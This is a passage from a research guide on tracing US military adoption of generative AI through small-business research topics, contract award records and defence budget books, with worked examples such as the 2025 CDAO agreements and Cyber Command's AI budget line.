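The Army's situational awareness topic is more modest than its name, since it addresses a model's general weaknesses. Sweetspot's *Dynamic Generative Large Language Model (LLM) for Continuous Situational Awareness* says firms would reduce bias, correct hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and improve summaries for military purposes. The next topic in the Army's numbering, on using an LLM to analyse possible courses of action, is closer to operational planning. HigherGov's *Large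 Language Model (LLM) Course of Action Analysis (COAA)* (2023) dates it to 3 October 2023, with a deadline almost a year later. Those look like the dates of the Army's annual announcement, and each batch of topics within it has its own schedule. The Department of the Army's *xTechScalable AI 2 Component-Specific Proposal Instructions* (2024), for example, give one batch of AI topics a preview date of 12 March 2024 and a deadline of 19 November.

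For that batch and the simulated data topic, the Army accepted proposals only from winners of a prize competition. The real selection therefore happened before the SBIR stage, so a small number of proposals would not mean that few firms were interested.

The remaining topics are mostly about desk work. According to Sweetspot's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Course and Content Creation and Conversion (GenAI4C)* (2025), the Marine Corps wanted LLMs to help instructors design courses and convert old material. The Air Force solicited its contracting tool as "Direct to Phase II", which lets firms skip the feasibility study if they have already done equivalent work with other funding. That suggests the office thought the technology was nearly ready. The Army topic in Sweetspot's *Large Language Models for System Security Engineering Analysis* is for a tool to help the teams that probe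 weapon systems for vulnerabilities.

The newest topic with a clear user is a Navy topic from spring 2026. Sweetspot's *E-2D Large Language Model Entity (ELLMENT)* (2026) describes an assistant for E-2D flight officers that would answer questions in real time from operational documents and mission data. According to the objective quoted in HigherGov's listing of the same title, the Navy wants the system to be "traceable, explainable, referenced". Phase II covers laboratory deployment and tests with operators, so the plan does not put the assistant on a flying aircraft before Phase III.

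AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, appeared in topics before 2026. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents for Cybersecurity Authority To Operate (ATO) Development*, a Navy topic listed by HigherGov, concerns the security approval that military software needs before it can run. Companies have also reported funded research on agents. Aptima, a defence research firm, completed a Phase I project with LLM agents that help planners find public information that could reveal military movements. Stottler Henke (2025), a small AI company, announced an Air Force contract for teams of LLM agents that draw on written doctrine, "initially for use in simulations".

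Generative AI still accounts for a small share of small-business research topics. The index in the Department of the Navy's instructions for the second round of 2025 lists 47 topics, two of which have "generative" in the title. The Navy had withdrawn a 48th after publication, so it helps to check that a topic was still open at its deadline.

### Where the trail of ALL ACES stops

In principle, a researcher can follow a topic by its number. The agency lists the firms it has selected, the Small Business Administration's site publishes each award with an abstract, and the procurement database should show later contracts.

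The public record for ALL ACES stops at the first of these steps. The Department of the Navy's *Navy 25.1 SBIR Selections* (2025), updated on 21 March 2025, has "TBD" beside its number, N251-062. By then, the list had four firms for the refuelling sensor and three for the refrigerator. Air Force topics in the same round closed only on 5 February, and the Pentagon has 90 days to notify winners, so the delay is not a sign of failure. According to the list, a selection is also not a contract award. The public evidence for ALL ACES is therefore a published topic with no named firm, award abstract or sum, which supports only stated interest.

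Starting from a company turns up more information but leaves other gaps. Stottler Henke's announcement includes Forensic, an LLM system to help analysts detect foreign influence campaigns in audio and video on social media. The firm had finished Phase I and was being paid by the Air Force to continue into Phase II. But it gave no topic number or award amount, and it described purchase by a military programme only as something to prepare for.

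Forensic probably doesn't belong to the cognitive warfare topic, although both involve the Air Force, LLMs and social media. The Air Force wrote that "Approaches solely focused on disinformation do not align with this topic", and Forensic detects foreign manipulation. A researcher should link a topic to an award only by the topic number in the award record.

The number may still not identify the office that wrote the topic. The National Academies' *DOD's SBIR/STTR Processes* (2026), a chapter of its programme review, explains that a second agency may fund Phase II after the original sponsor has declined. An agency can also give the same firm a further Phase II award without competition.

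### How often topics lead to contracts

GAO's figures cover proposals and Phase I awards much better than Phase III. In fiscal 2022, the Pentagon made awards for 32% of proposals on conventional topics and 30% of those on open topics. Of the firms that won a Phase I award in fiscal 2019, 41% of those on conventional topics and 42% of those on open topics had reached Phase II by the end of fiscal 2022. These rates predate almost all generative AI topics. They also cannot be multiplied together, because the 2022 awards include both Phase I and Phase II.

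These are rates per proposal and per award. GAO gives no rate per topic, which a researcher with a list of topics would want. The Navy's list provides limited evidence. By 21 March 2025, the Navy had decided five ordinary Phase I topics, choosing 15 firms across four of them and none for the fifth.

If four firms win Phase I awards under a topic and each has an independent 41% chance of reaching Phase II, the chance that at least one does is 88%. The real figure is probably lower, since an office that loses interest in a topic may drop all its firms at once. But it is likely to be well above 41%, so a generative AI topic with several Phase I awards has a good chance of producing a prototype.

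Nobody has a reliable figure for how often small-business research awards lead to purchases. The procurement database has an optional field for marking Phase III contracts, and GAO found that it could not reliably match the marked contracts to earlier awards. According to the National Academies, the Pentagon has no central database linking the phases, and officials often fail to record Phase III contracts as such. The limited evidence available suggests that going straight from Phase II to procurement is relatively rare. Phase III money more often pays for further research.

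The Army's Ask Sage contract is an exception, a Phase III deal whose ceiling reached $200 million. Companies value Phase III status because it means they can receive a contract without competition, which probably explains the single bid on the Army's record. The status does not mean that the Army once requested a chatbot in a published topic, because any work that "derives from, extends, or completes" an earlier SBIR project qualifies.

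### Why an open topic reveals little about need

Open topics, unlike conventional ones, generally let firms choose the problem, so their text can contain almost no detail. The entire objective of the CDAO's *Generative AI BAA Open Topic* (2024) is "Identify Generative AI Applications/Technologies". Phase I was for firms still working out how their product could fit one of the office's missions, and the description mentions better services to citizens, which is not really a military requirement. The topic shows that in October 2024 the office wanted to see what small firms had, but not what the office lacked.

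The volume of proposals on open topics mostly reflects supply. In fiscal 2023, the Pentagon received 8,281 proposals on its 38 open topics and 7,742 on all the conventional ones, or about 218 per open topic and 17 per conventional topic. Most of the open proposals went to the Air Force. According to AFWERX (2025), the Air Force's innovation arm, the purpose of an open Phase I is to find the fit between "your validated non-defense commercial product" and the defence market. AFWERX makes about 700 such awards a year, each worth up to $75,000 for three months. A company that announces one as an Air Force contract for generative AI has received a small award to look for a defence customer.

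AFWERX's *Open Topic* page says that Phase II, by contrast, offers up to $1.25 million and requires the firm to work with an Air Force customer and an end user who have signed a memorandum. With open topics, the Phase II award is therefore the first good evidence of need, and a researcher should look for the office that signed the memorandum.

Topics with "open" in the title are often fairly narrow. GAO's analysts hid the labels and scored each topic on how specifically it defined the problem, the technology and the stage of development. They rated more than half of the open topics "somewhat narrow", as they did nearly all the conventional ones. One of these open topics asked for 5G radio links inside buildings such as warehouses and hangars. At five of the twelve agencies, open topics were no broader than the others. The broadest, about 15% of the open topics, all came from the Air Force.

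### The gap of 2025–26

The six-month lapse in SBIR's legal authority ran from about the end of fiscal 2025 until April 2026, so a chart of new topics by month has a gap unrelated to military interest in AI. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil during that gap, in December 2025, so the chart could wrongly suggest that interest collapsed just as the whole workforce gained access to a chatbot.

Commercial copies of topic listings can hide the lapse in the programme's authority. Sweetspot lists several Space Force topics as opening on 10 December 2025 and closing on 31 December, when the programme had no authority. Those dates were presumably plans that the lapse disrupted, so a count based on them would probably overstate activity that winter.

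Publication resumed quickly after the lapse, and the Navy posted the E-2D topic on 13 April 2026. Topics take two to four months to draft, so staff probably wrote this one during the lapse, and some other topics from that spring may be older still. A burst of topics in spring 2026 would therefore be partly a backlog.

According to the Navy SBIR/STTR Program's *Transitions Newsletter* (2026), each agency must now also cap the number of Phase I and Direct to Phase II proposals that one company may submit. Agencies can set the cap by year, solicitation or topic. Fewer proposals per topic after April 2026 may therefore reflect the caps. It is safest to compare similar types of topics from before October 2025 and after April 2026, and to mark the months between as missing.

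Awards from the new topics will take time to appear. The Small Business Administration's guideline is to make awards within 180 days of a topic's closing date. The E-2D topic closed on 3 June, which put its target at 30 November 2026. The Pentagon met the guideline for only 62% of its conventional awards in fiscal 2022. Even if the Navy signed on time, the 90-day hold on defence contract records means the contract might not show in the database until the end of February 2027.

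### Early warning or speculation

Some topics do give early warning of what a service means to acquire. The National Academies found that the Missile Defense Agency bases its topics on gaps in its capabilities, and the Defense Logistics Agency bases its topics on needs that its field staff report. Army teams learn what the managers of acquisition programmes want before the Army approves a topic. The Navy's topic for an E-2D assistant names the aircraft and a specific group of users, probably because somebody responsible for the aircraft asked for it.

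There is also a strong case for treating topics as speculative requests by single offices. Federal law requires agencies with large outside research budgets to run an SBIR programme, and the Pentagon awarded $2.3 billion in fiscal 2022 through SBIR and a smaller programme for joint work with research institutions. Offices therefore have money for ideas that no commander has asked for, and the National Academies found that some agencies treat the programme mainly as an obligation. One specialist can also have a lot of influence. In the Navy, the person who writes a topic helps review the proposals, and the technical contact for that subject makes the final decision. Some offices use topics to explore, and their managers told the National Academies that even a failed project can teach them something.

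Both accounts are true of some topics, and a topic's text usually helps to show which one applies. A named programme, a clearance requirement or a signed customer is evidence of real intention. By that test, the E-2D assistant is the strongest of the generative AI topics here, ALL ACES is in the middle, and the cognitive warfare topic is near the bottom, although it would attract the most press attention. The evidence supports writing that an Air Force office wanted to explore LLMs for influence operations, but not that the Air Force was acquiring them.

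Topics are mainly useful for spotting specialised products early, since the military can get general ones faster by buying them. Proposals for the Marine Corps' course-writing tool were due on 21 May 2025. Awards can take 180 days, Phase I takes six months and Phase II takes 18 to 24, so a prototype could not be expected before late 2027, even without the lapse. By then, Marine instructors will have had GenAI.mil for almost two years, and some will probably have been using it to write courses throughout that time.

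## Following contract awards and the money in them

Research topics and bid notices show what a military office wants, while an award record shows that the office signed a deal, with whom, and how much money it committed. That amount is often far less than the figure in the news. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies worth up to $800 million in total, but it committed about $8 million at signing.

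### The fields of an award record

HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the official entry for OpenAI's agreement, has most of the fields a researcher needs. Its title is the contract's identifier. HQ0883 is the code of the CDAO's buying office, 25 is the fiscal year, 9 marks an OTA prototype agreement, and 0012 is a serial number. A framework contract has a D in place of the 9, and an order under a framework contract has an F. Some sources print the identifier with hyphens, as HQ0883-25-9-0012, so it helps to search for both forms.

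The description in an award record is often only a few words. For Anthropic's agreement, listed on HigherGov as *HQ08832590014*, it is only "FRONTIER AI ANTHROPIC PROTOTYPE". The description of OpenAI's agreement has several sentences that match the Pentagon's press notice, but they don't name a task or a user either.

The product code sometimes helps clarify a short description. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* describes US Cyber Command's $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI as "AI PLATFORM TRAINING", which could mean training a model or teaching staff to use one. The product code is U012, for IT courses, so teaching is more likely. The CDAO agreements have a less helpful code, DA10, which covers any kind of business software delivered online.

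Other fields are less reliable. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement under the Pentagon's research and engineering office and Anthropic's under the Office of the Secretary of Defense, although the CDAO signed both, so it is safer to search by office code than by the buyer's name. The listed place of performance for OpenAI's agreement is Las Vegas, but according to the press notice, most of the work would happen around Washington. The industry code is blank on all these agreements, which matters for studies that sort federal AI spending by industry, such as that of Denford and colleagues. Commercial sites also add information, some of it out of date. HigherGov's entry for Anthropic's 2025 agreement lists Dianne Feinstein, who died in 2023, as one of California's senators.

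### Four ceilings of $200 million

The Pentagon announces large contracts on the day it awards them. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) covers three of the four agreements, and a notice from the previous month covers the fourth, with OpenAI.

| Company | Name in the record | Agreement number | Announced | Ceiling | Obligated at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | June 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 |
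| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 |
| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 |

The last row is partly an inference. The CDAO named xAI as the fourth company, but the notice and HigherGov's record of *HQ08832590015* both list AIQ Phase LLC. The office, date, sum and consecutive agreement number leave little doubt that this is xAI's agreement. A search for "xAI" or "Grok" would not have found it.

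The obligations add up to $7,999,992, or 1% of the combined ceiling. The companies were mostly careful to distinguish the ceiling from actual spending. Anthropic announced an agreement "with a $200 million ceiling", and Kelly (2025), a Google vice-president, also used the word "ceiling". But Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported that the Pentagon was "going to spend almost $1 billion". According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*, the four companies would compete for task orders under a new contract vehicle. But the notices describe four separate agreements, and a researcher would find no competing orders.

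A small first obligation is normal. On the same day as the AI agreements, the Air Force announced a $464 million contract for maintaining a base in Oklahoma and obligated $15,000 of it. The Marine Corps signed a $17 million framework contract for training software and obligated nothing.

Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reported that OpenAI's deal had a $2 million obligation and a completion date of July 2026. It contrasted the deal with big IT contracts that spread a huge headline figure over many years and guarantee only a small part of it. HigherGov's entry now shows that the end date has moved to June 2027 while total obligations are still $2.0 million, which makes OpenAI's agreement look rather like one of those contracts.

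HigherGov's copy of the OpenAI record shows the agreement as 50% complete, which dates the copy to about the middle of June 2026. The record was last changed on 31 March. The copies for Anthropic, xAI and Google (Google's is *HQ08832590013*) show 13% of a two-year term complete, which dates them to about October 2025, so they can't include any money that the CDAO added later. The best-supported conclusion is that the department obligated $8 million across the four agreements in 2025 and had added almost nothing to OpenAI's by the end of March 2026.

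### What a modification can change

Contract modifications are numbered, so P00003 is the third that the buying office has issued. Some sound like spending but involve none. For example, the War Department's *Contracts for May 5, 2026* (2026) lists a "$100,300,000 modification" to the drone maker Anduril's contract for networking space sensors. The modification raised the contract's ceiling to $200 million, but the Air Force obligated no funds.

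By contrast, OpenAI's agreement gained new work but almost no new money. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version, numbered P00003, on 6 February 2026. A further amendment on 27 February extended the deal to classified networks. Days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described new contract language on surveillance, also as an amendment. HigherGov's copy shows only an extra year and a one-dollar increase in potential value, from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999, so anyone tracking only the sums would have seen almost no change.

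The "potential award" field is also misleading, because it should hold the ceiling but for these agreements it holds the obligation. The $200 million appears on HigherGov's page only because the site reprints the press notice. Adding up the potential values in the database gives about $8 million for the four agreements, while adding up the press notices gives $800 million. If the data behind the Brookings study came from the same field, the study's $91.8 billion in potential value includes almost nothing for the best-known AI agreements the Pentagon has signed.

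The ceiling is still arguably worth taking seriously, because it shows how much the office thought it might want and leaves room to add work without negotiating a new agreement. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found that later versions of the 2025 agreements added deliverables, though the government redacted what they were. The obligation understates what the military spends on these companies' models, because some of the use runs through other contracts. Both figures belong in a table, in separate columns and with the date of the copy.

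### How a $3.5 million award went unnoticed

Cyber Command's agreement with OpenAI is small, but the command obligated the whole $3.5 million at signing, on 16 October 2025. Poulson points out in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that this is about 75% more than the amount obligated under OpenAI's "$200 million" deal. The Cyber Command agreement got almost no attention, largely because of the publication rules.

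The Pentagon's daily notices cover only large awards. Sachin Subramanian, who runs the contract-search company Sweetspot, puts the threshold at $9 million, so a $3.5 million agreement would not have appeared. USAspending would not have shown it either, because, according to Poulson, the site leaves out other transaction agreements (OTAs). That left the main contract database, FPDS, where defence records appear after a 90-day delay. HigherGov's copy of the record shows 25% of a one-year term elapsed, which dates the copy to about mid-January 2026, just when the delay would have ended. Public search on FPDS.gov closed about six weeks later, so there was little time to find the record there without an account.

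These gaps affect AI purchases more than most others because the Pentagon buys so much AI through OTAs. A researcher who searches only USAspending will find none of the five agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI described here.

Missing subcontractors are harder to detect. HigherGov lists zero subcontracts on all five agreements. There may be none, the companies may not have reported them, or the other firms may be suppliers whose bills don't count as subcontracts. Some subcontract entries are also false. The security researcher Ronald Lovelace inserted the $1 subcontracts that Poulson reported, two of them for OpenAI. He told Poulson that the amounts could have been anything. Some years earlier, Poulson had found a $1 billion subcontract from Palantir to itself, with a homeless shelter in the description. An unexpected subcontract to a model maker therefore needs a second source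 before it counts as evidence.

### The May 2026 agreements for classified networks

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put eight companies' technology on its secret and most highly classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but gives no sums or agreement numbers. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that some companies were already on contract and others were still finalising details. It also noted that the department had not said how much, "if anything", it was paying.

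*Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) lists three of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (through xAI), as already part of the arrangement. The Intercept reports that all three made follow-up deals to their 2025 agreements after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which had refused to allow classified use without certain limits. Only OpenAI's amended contract is public.

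| Company | Older public record | Public award record for classified AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 prototype agreement | Same agreement, amended 27 February 2026; the database entry does not mention classified networks |
| Google | 2025 prototype agreement; cloud framework | None found |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 2025 prototype agreement, as AIQ Phase | None found |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | Cloud framework | None found |
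| NVIDIA, Reflection | None found | None found |

The framework in the table is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a $9 billion arrangement under which four cloud companies compete for orders. It predates the May announcement, so it is not evidence about the new agreements.

"None found" is weak evidence that no contract exists, especially for NVIDIA, Reflection and SpaceX, because the search for those three was brief. The 90-day hold can no longer explain a missing record, since a contract signed on 1 May would have become public around the end of July. But a company may have contracted under an unfamiliar name, as xAI did, or the contract may be classified. There may also have been no payment to record. The Pentagon's release says the companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities", which would fit a deal in which they bear the cost.

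Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the defence secretary on 6 July that the department had given no details of the eight contracts except that they permitted "lawful operational use". She asked for their full text and for the reason the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released any AI model.

### Fortune's 2024 count and the Maven contract

An earlier attempt to add up this spending shows how much the total depends on how officials file contracts. In *The U.S. defense and homeland security departments have paid $700 million*, a Fortune analysis, Hays (2024) examined public award and spending data for AI and generative AI work. In the two years after ChatGPT's release, the Defense Department awarded roughly $670 million to nearly 323 companies, 20% more than in 2021 and 2022. Homeland Security awarded $22 million to 20 companies in 2022 and 2023, more than triple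 its total for the previous two years.

The count is hard to reproduce because Fortune did not publish its search terms. The two departments' periods also differ, and the first department's period overlaps slightly with its baseline. Fortune describes the money as paid in the headline but mostly as awarded in the text. The article is most useful for two things Fortune left out of the total.

One was Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System, software that brings together battlefield data. The contract was worth up to $480 million over five years, equal to almost three-quarters of the defence total. Government records did not mark it as AI, and they listed it separately from ordinary awards because it was a framework contract, which the database calls an "indefinite delivery vehicle". The only order under it at the time was for $70 million, to design a new user interface.

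The other omission was a group of 83 framework contracts for generative AI work, each with a potential value between $4 million and $60 million. Fortune expected total spending to go "well in excess of $1 billion" by 2025 if each contract paid even a few million dollars. At $4 million each, they would have added $332 million and brought the total to just over $1 billion, so spending well above that would have required larger payments.

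The largest contracts in Fortune's list went to integrators such as ECS and Palantir, but the model makers now hold agreements of their own. Counts have also grown a great deal, though the $7.2 billion in the latest Brookings study comes from a different method and a longer period, so the two totals can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

Maven has changed the most. In July 2025, the CDAO listed it among the platforms through which staff could reach generative models. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that by the following February, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Breaking Defense identifies the product as Palantir's Maven toolkit. A contract that the records did not mark as AI in 2024 had thus become the military's main route to an LLM on classified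 networks. Anthropic's own award record, which lists $2 million for a prototype, does not show this. A search for "AI" in contract descriptions would still miss Maven unless somebody has rewritten the entry.

### Purchases that hide the model

Maven, for example, bundles a model into a larger platform. The buyer pays for the platform, the award names the platform's maker, and the model inside can change without a new contract. The CDAO says that Advana, the Pentagon's data analysis platform, also contains generative models.

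Records of cloud contracts also don't show which AI models, if any, an office uses. HigherGov's *HC105023D0002 W519TC25FA214* is a $3.7 million Army order from September 2025 for Google's cloud services, up to the secret level. HigherGov's *HC105023D0002-HC105025F0041*, a Navy order for up to $6.8 million, has the description "ENTERPRISE CLOUD OFFERINGS". The records would look the same whether either office used Google's Gemini models every day or only stored files.

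A cloud order alone would not have revealed Africa Command's purchase of OpenAI tools. The Intercept learned of it from the command's justification for skipping competition. The command had to explain what was special about Microsoft, so it named "OpenAI tools" along with search, language processing and data analysis. The Defense Information Systems Agency approved the request. Such justifications are among the best places to look for a model that the order doesn't name, though this one was not meant for the public. The date of a cloud order also helps a little. Microsoft began selling GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023, so an earlier order could not have included it at signing.

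When an office buys AI through a reseller, the contract record names the reseller instead of the company that built the model. Orders for the Army's Workspace name Ask Sage, whichever model the soldiers choose. Searching by reseller finds these orders, but because most resellers offer several models, it shows only that the office had access to a particular model.

Some access now costs too little to leave a record. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced ChatGPT for federal agencies at $1 per agency, and in September it announced xAI's Grok at $0.42 per organisation. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announces free licences, which normally cost $15 per user per month, and half-price usage. These sums are far below the threshold for reporting a contract. The announcements don't list which military offices have signed up, and award data are unlikely to show it. As prices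 fall, recorded spending could drop while use rises.

### Purchase, access and use

Purchase is the highest stage of adoption that an award record can show, and many awards show only an earlier stage. The four 2025 agreements appear from their own records to be funded research, since the department paid for prototypes out of its research budget. Cyber Command's agreement is a purchase, apparently of training. The Navy's order for "enterprise cloud offerings" is also a purchase, but the record doesn't show that the Navy was buying generative AI.

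Contract awards don't show when military users get access to a model, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere. Access can come long after signing, particularly on classified networks, where the service must first pass a security review. When the Pentagon announced the May agreements, it did not say when the models would be available, and Reflection had not yet released a public model.

Access is also a poor guide to use. An office may buy licences that few people open, or staff may try a chatbot once and go back to their old methods. The Pentagon reported in May 2026 that over 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil in five months and had written "tens of millions" of prompts. If that means between 20 and 90 million, the average person wrote between 15 and 69 prompts, or roughly 3 to 14 a month. Some may have rebuilt their daily work around the tool, while others probably asked a question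 or two in December and never returned, but the Pentagon counts them all as users.

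## Reading defence budget documents

Award records show what an office has bought, while budget documents show what it plans to pay for over the next few years and what it has promised Congress in return. The latest set, from April 2026, covers fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027).

### How the books are laid out

The Pentagon publishes separate justification books for research, procurement and running costs (officially "operation and maintenance"). One office's AI work can be spread across all three. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* notes that US Cyber Command asks for money in each, so anyone who reads only the research book will miss part of the command's request.

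The quickest way to start is with two summary lists, the R-1 for research and the P-1 for procurement. Each line in the R-1 is a "programme element" with a title and a number. The letters at the end of the number identify the owner, such as A for the Army, J for the Joint Staff and JCY for Cyber Command. For each line, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) gives the actual figure for 2025, the sum Congress enacted for 2026 and the request for 2027.

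The books then explain each programme element and the projects within it. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) for the Joint Staff, the headquarters that supports the country's top military officer, include a line for the Joint Staff's AI office.

| Part of the entry | What it holds | Joint Staff AI office |
|---|---|---|
| Cost table | Sums for past years, the request and four later years | $12.5 million in 2025, $14.4 million in 2026, $67.0 million in 2027, $85.5 million by 2031 |
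| Mission description | The purpose | Better data behind the Chairman's advice to the president |
| Programme change summary | Changes since the last request | Congress cut $0.1 million from 2026 |
| Accomplishments and planned programmes | Work by year | Digital orders book, crisis displays, a new data platform |
| Increase/decrease statement | The reason for a change in the sum | More automation, and the new platform |
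| Acquisition strategy | How the office will buy | CDAO tools, plus contract support |

This budget line has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title and its funding more than quadruples in a year, but its text never mentions generative AI or language models. The new platform is for "AI-enabled" tools and may well host an LLM, but the wording alone is not enough to list the line as a generative AI project.

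Each research line also has a budget activity number, from 6.1 to 6.8. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, 6.1 to 6.3 cover science and technology, while 6.4, 6.5 and 6.7 cover work that applies existing knowledge to current or near-term needs. The number is only a rough guide to how advanced the work is. For example, the Joint Staff's AI office is listed under 6.6, management support, although it is building software.

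### Searching a book and following a line

A search for "LLM" is too narrow. HigherGov's summary of the Army line *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies* mentions "language technologies", and its summary of another Army line, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Advanced Technologies*, mentions "foundational models". Other useful terms are "generative", "agentic" and "retrieval augmented generation", a method in which a model looks up documents before it answers. HigherGov's summaries are good for finding a line, but any quotation should come from the budget book itself.

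The Joint Staff's PDF has a data copy of the whole book attached at the end, so search results can appear twice. The copy also contains text that the printed pages leave out, including the entries for 2025. Those entries should record what the office accomplished, but one of them, on assessing command systems, reads like an old plan. It says the staff will "continue to address warfighter needs" and lists a milestone for late 2025 as still to come. A researcher shouldn't cite a passage like that as proof that the work happened.

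Comparing a budget line across years takes at least two books, and preferably three. For fiscal 2026, the request is in the 2026 book, the amount Congress enacted is in the 2027 book, and the actual figure will be in the 2028 book. The wording also has to come from the original book, because offices revise it in later ones. The 2027 book's version of the Joint Staff's 2026 plans refers to the "Secretary of War", a title the administration adopted only after the 2026 books came out.

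Several things can break the comparison:

- Codes change. Cyber Command's book in the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Budget Estimates* (2024) includes a table of project codes that had changed, so it is safer to follow the title and the text as well.
- Work moves. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* shows a request of $0 for 2026 on a line whose work the department had moved elsewhere.
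- Staff make mistakes. The Joint Staff's 2027 book admits that a "data entry error" swapped the 2026 sums of two training projects, $18.0 million and $7.4 million.
- Projections can be missing. The 2026 request included none for 2027, so nobody can tell from it whether a jump in 2027 was already planned.

### Cyber Command's AI line in two budgets

One of the clearest requests for LLMs is in Cyber Command's research budget, in a project called "AI for Cyber Operations". The table draws on press accounts of the 2026 and 2027 budget books, mainly DefenseScoop for 2026 and Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) for 2027.

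| | Fiscal 2026 request | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $5 million | $138 million |
| Main work | Data standards and 90-day pilots | Spreading AI task forces and pilots across the command |
| Users | Cyber National Mission Force, an elite unit | Teams throughout the command |
| Technology | AI and machine learning | Generative models, retrieval augmented generation, AI agents, LLM access at several classification levels |
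| Later years | No projections | $124 million, $50 million and $47 million for 2028 to 2030 |

According to MeriTalk, each 90-day cycle in the 2026 plan would test AI on a specific operational problem and look for its limits. By 2027, the command wanted to make the pilots part of normal work. The stated uses include choosing and analysing targets, planning attacks, speeding up malware analysis and training cyber staff. The later wording is much better evidence that the command intends to give operational units access to LLMs. It is still a request, so it supports only stated interest on the six-stage scale until Congress provides the money.

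The 2,660% increase is correct but makes the change look more sudden than it was. Cyber Command set up its AI task force in 2024 and created the 2026 project by moving money from its running costs into research, so AI work was under way before the research budget had a line for it. The $138 million also covers more than generative AI, and Breaking Defense does not report how much of it is for generative AI alone.

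The planned fall to $47 million by 2030 is harder to explain. The command may expect high set-up costs, or it may plan to pay for the tools from its operating budget once they are in regular use. Figures for later years are also projections, which the department can change in the next budget.

The R-1 does not show this project separately because it is part of a programme element, which HigherGov's *Cyber Operations Technology Support* lists at $903 million for fiscal 2026. The AI project was about half of one per cent of that amount.

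### The headline totals

The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) includes a request for $58.5 billion for AI and for CJADC2, the effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. A later chapter of the same book labels the whole sum "investment in AI". Most of the money is for computing infrastructure.

| Part of the $58.5 billion | Sum |
|---|---|
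| "AI Arsenal": government-owned supercomputers and data centres, with extra commercial capacity | $46.0 billion |
| Adding AI to platforms, systems and workflows | $6.8 billion |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion |
| AI research | $2.2 billion |
| Not itemised (by subtraction) | $1.2 billion |

Some of this money would support generative AI, because large models need data centres and Maven has been a route to LLMs on classified networks. But the same computers could also process drone video or run simulations. The book describes GenAI.mil without listing a separate amount for it.

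The $46.0 billion is also "mandatory" money spread over several years. It depends on Congress passing a separate bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by simple majority. Without that bill, $12.5 billion of the total would remain. Part of the $46.0 billion seems to be in the procurement budget, where Defence Blog, a military news site, found a new line for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". The line had no money in 2025 or 2026, and all of its 2027 request is mandatory.

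The Overview Book lists a separate total of $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems in the air, on land and at sea. Adding this to the AI total gives $112.5 billion, almost half of it for drones and similar systems.

Three drone figures are easy to confuse because they are nearly the same size. The $54.0 billion includes $39.2 billion from a programme called Drone Dominance. Drone Dominance totals $53.6 billion because it also includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports a request of $54.6 billion for a single office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million a year earlier. The three figures overlap heavily, so adding them would count much of the money more than once.

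The CDAO's unit for generative AI pilots had $100 million across fiscal 2024 and 2025 to work on 15 uses, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Creates Rapid Capabilities Cell To Speed DoD Adoption Of Leading AI*. That was before the 2025 agreements with the model makers, so the figure is no guide to current spending, but it shows how small a budget for generative AI pilots can be compared with one for data centres.

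The headline totals can also miss generative AI. Offices often pay for software licences from running costs, as the Army's Criminal Investigation Division did with H2O.ai. Some research is secret. For example, HigherGov's *Special Programs* lists a $10.6 million Special Operations Command request for fiscal 2026 whose details appear only in a classified annual report to Congress. GAO has found that the department cannot fully count its own AI projects, so there is no better official total.

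### Requests, appropriations and money moved during the year

The administration requests funds, and Congress decides by law how much to appropriate. In its fiscal 2026 R-1, the Department of Defense requested $33.9 billion in ordinary (discretionary) funds for defence-wide research, the account that pays for the CDAO and Cyber Command. Congress provided $35.0 billion, according to OpenOMB's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-wide*, a copy of the White House budget office's release of the money. The president signed the law on 3 February 2026, four months into the fiscal year.

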